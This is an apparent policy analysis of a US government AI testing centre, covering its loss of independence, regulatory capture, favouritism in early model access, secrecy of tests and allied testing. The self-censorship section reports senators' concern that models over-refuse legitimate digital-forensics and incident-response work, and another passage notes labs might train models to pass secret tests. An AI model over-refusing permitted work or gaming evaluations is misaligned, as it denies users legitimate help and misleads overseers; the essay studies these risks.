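CAISSI's testers have moved closer to the White House over the same period. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months before.

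A White House official explained the move to The Information by saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to the people making AI decisions. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI, and instead pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science and technology council.

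CAISI is badly placed to resist pressure. In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the paperwork, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

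The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported doubts in June about whether the centre could still share its findings, and members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. The lack of published research is a loss even for people who mainly want American AI to succeed. Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote in June that more of the centre's research would strengthen American developers of models and benchmarks.

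A tester's independence affects how much anyone can learn from its results. Suppose one new model in five is dangerous, and a tester spots the danger nine times out of ten and never raises a false alarm. A clean report lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 2%. If the tester's superiors report half of the alarming results as clean, a clean report lowers it only to about 12%. People who suspect this have to discount every clean report, even if no result has been misreported.

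There is good evidence that testers' incentives change what they report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment did not test political pressure, but a civil servant whose job depends on pleasing the White House also has a reason to report what it wants to hear.

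Closer ties could still do some good. Supporters of the change told the Associated Press that the centre might gain prominence and perhaps funding. An alarming test result is also of little use if nobody senior reads it. UK AISI is also part of a government department, yet it publishes embarrassing findings about models and about its own mistakes. So CAISSI could probably work closely with the White House and remain credible if officials could not easily dismiss its director and the law required it to publish its main findings after each release.

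No public evidence shows that anyone has changed or suppressed a CAISSI finding. But the centre has stopped publishing, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing if someone had.

### Capture

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of regulatory capture in AI. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control over information. The interviews record how experts think capture happens but don't measure how often it does.

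Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). To prove capture, a critic must show that a policy shifted from the public interest towards the industry's, and that the industry's own efforts plausibly caused much of the shift. Few accusations about the voluntary framework meet this standard. The labs' access is well documented. Officials went through the document with leading AI companies while keeping it from the public, and Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed it. The final order also gave the government much less time with a model than the draft Trump abandoned, which suits the labs. But proving capture would also require evidence that 30 days is too short and that the labs' lobbying shortened the period.

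In June, officials forced Anthropic to take its best models offline and persuaded OpenAI to delay a launch, which is evidence against the idea that the labs control their overseers. A regulator controlled by the labs would be unlikely to do either, although it might restrict one company to please another.

Weak agencies are easier to capture because they have to rely on companies for information. CISA is one of the agencies behind the classified tests. The Trump administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

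Voluntary cooperation has saved many lives in American aviation, but aviation also has the best-known example of a regulator growing too close to a company. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee found that agency managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did this certification work said they felt undue pressure. The agency had shared accident data with airlines without giving up any decisions, but it gave some up when it let Boeing's staff approve Boeing's work.

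By the same reasoning, AI labs' engineers can work alongside government testers and explain a model to them without weakening oversight much. The danger grows if the engineers also choose the tests or decide whether the model has passed.

### Favouritism

The government has many opportunities to favour particular companies because, as its index shows, it clears trusted partners one model at a time. Early access is valuable because a bank that can search its systems with a new model weeks before its competitors is safer than they are. Officials said the partner lists came from the labs' confidential customer lists, which suggests that organisations that already do business with a leading lab have a better chance of getting in. This can disadvantage a small hospital even if nobody is corrupt.

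Personal contacts also matter. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the official who heard Amazon's concerns about Anthropic in June, although he did not directly oversee AI testing. A company with equally good evidence but no access to a cabinet member might have waited much longer to be heard.

FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reported that a federal judge ruled in August that the administration had also treated Anthropic unlawfully, although an appeals court has since upheld a related designation. Neither case was about releasing models, so they show why people distrust the administration's motives but do not show that it has abused the framework.

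No public evidence shows that an organisation became a trusted partner through political loyalty, or that officials delayed a model to help a rival. The Center for American Progress described scenarios in which the president favours his own party or a company his family has invested in, but these are explicitly hypothetical. They are hard to rule out, however, because the names of the partners and the reasons for choosing them are secret.

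Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, would move these decisions to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". A quicker step would be to let an inspector general, an official who audits a department from the inside, compare the organisations that officials accepted with those they rejected. The inspector could report whether officials had applied the same criteria to every organisation, without naming any of the organisations.

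### Self-censorship

A lab that fears retaliation might make its models refuse too many legitimate requests. In their August letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), the senators warned that labs were "overcorrecting" in response to a government process they couldn't see into. They mentioned a model whose refusals made it much less useful for digital forensics and incident response, the work of finding out how an attacker got into a network and removing them. The senators feared that customers would turn to Chinese models instead.

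This is the best public evidence of self-censorship, but it is weak. A lab could have made its model too cautious without any pressure from Washington. Anthropic accepted more false alarms as part of the fix that ended the June ban, but officials had openly demanded stronger safeguards. Researchers could test for self-censorship by giving the same routine security tasks to models released before and after June. A rise in refusals across several labs, with no matching drop in successful jailbreaks, would suggest that the labs were protecting themselves more than the public.

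Labs might also criticise the government less if they work closely with it. Anthropic and OpenAI don't fit this prediction very well, since Anthropic sued the administration and OpenAI publicly said that government-controlled access should not become the norm. But both can afford good lawyers, while a start-up that needs one favourable decision has far more to lose, and its silence would leave no record. Fear of speaking out is easier to document inside the government. The Associated Press' two sources on CAISSI had already left their jobs but insisted on anonymity to protect colleagues who still worked there.

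### What needs to stay secret

The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. Labs might train their models to pass them, and a realistic test of hacking ability may contain working methods of attack. Publishing the threshold might also help attackers a little by showing which of the models not covered came closest to it, although a score means much less to someone who hasn't seen the test.

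Confidentiality also encourages labs to share more. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* calls the order's confidentiality and intellectual property protections critical for developers who want to keep their models from spreading further, including through public records requests. Confidential reporting has worked in aviation too. But these arguments support confidentiality only for what companies hand over, not for the government's own rules.

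| Part of the framework | Reason for secrecy | What officials could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answers | Strong: attackers could learn from them and labs could train on them | The kinds of skill the tests cover |
| Threshold score | Moderate: a developer could aim just below it | A promise to tell each developer its own result |
| Flaws that testers find | Strong until the lab repairs them | A summary after the repair |
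| Names of trusted partners | Moderate: thieves would know where to look for a model | The number of partners, with their industries and countries |
| Criteria for choosing partners | Weak | The full criteria |
| Deadlines and appeals | Very weak | The full procedure |
| Counts of decisions | Weak: with so few labs, a total could identify one | Totals after a delay of several months |

Even the partners' names may need less protection than officials claim. Anthropic publicly named many of the companies that received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and those companies were prominent targets.

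The United States already handles other sensitive business decisions more openly. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security. It keeps companies' filings confidential and often relies on classified evidence. But by law it has 45 days for a review and normally another 45 for an investigation, and it publishes its number of cases each year.

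Companies also have some right to answer the evidence against them. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Courts can't overrule the president's judgement about national security in these cases, but even this limited form of appeal is more than any AI lab is publicly known to have under the voluntary framework.

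### Testing by allies

Secrecy also leaves America's allies unsure whether they will have access to the labs' models. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner asks whether the framework stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The July talks covered access abroad, but officials have not disclosed what they decided. Britain has reason to worry because the June export order made no exception for allies.

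UK AISI still examined a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release, so the framework has not cut Britain off completely. Nobody outside the arrangement knows whether Anthropic needed the US government's permission, whether American testers had to examine the model first, or whether a British bank or hospital can become a trusted partner.

The US government has some reason to limit sharing, because each additional government with access to an unreleased model is another place it could be stolen from. But denying Britain access would also hurt the American public. UK AISI is far better funded than CAISI and still publishes its findings. While CAISI's reports remain private, Americans depend on a British institute for much of the independent evidence about American models.
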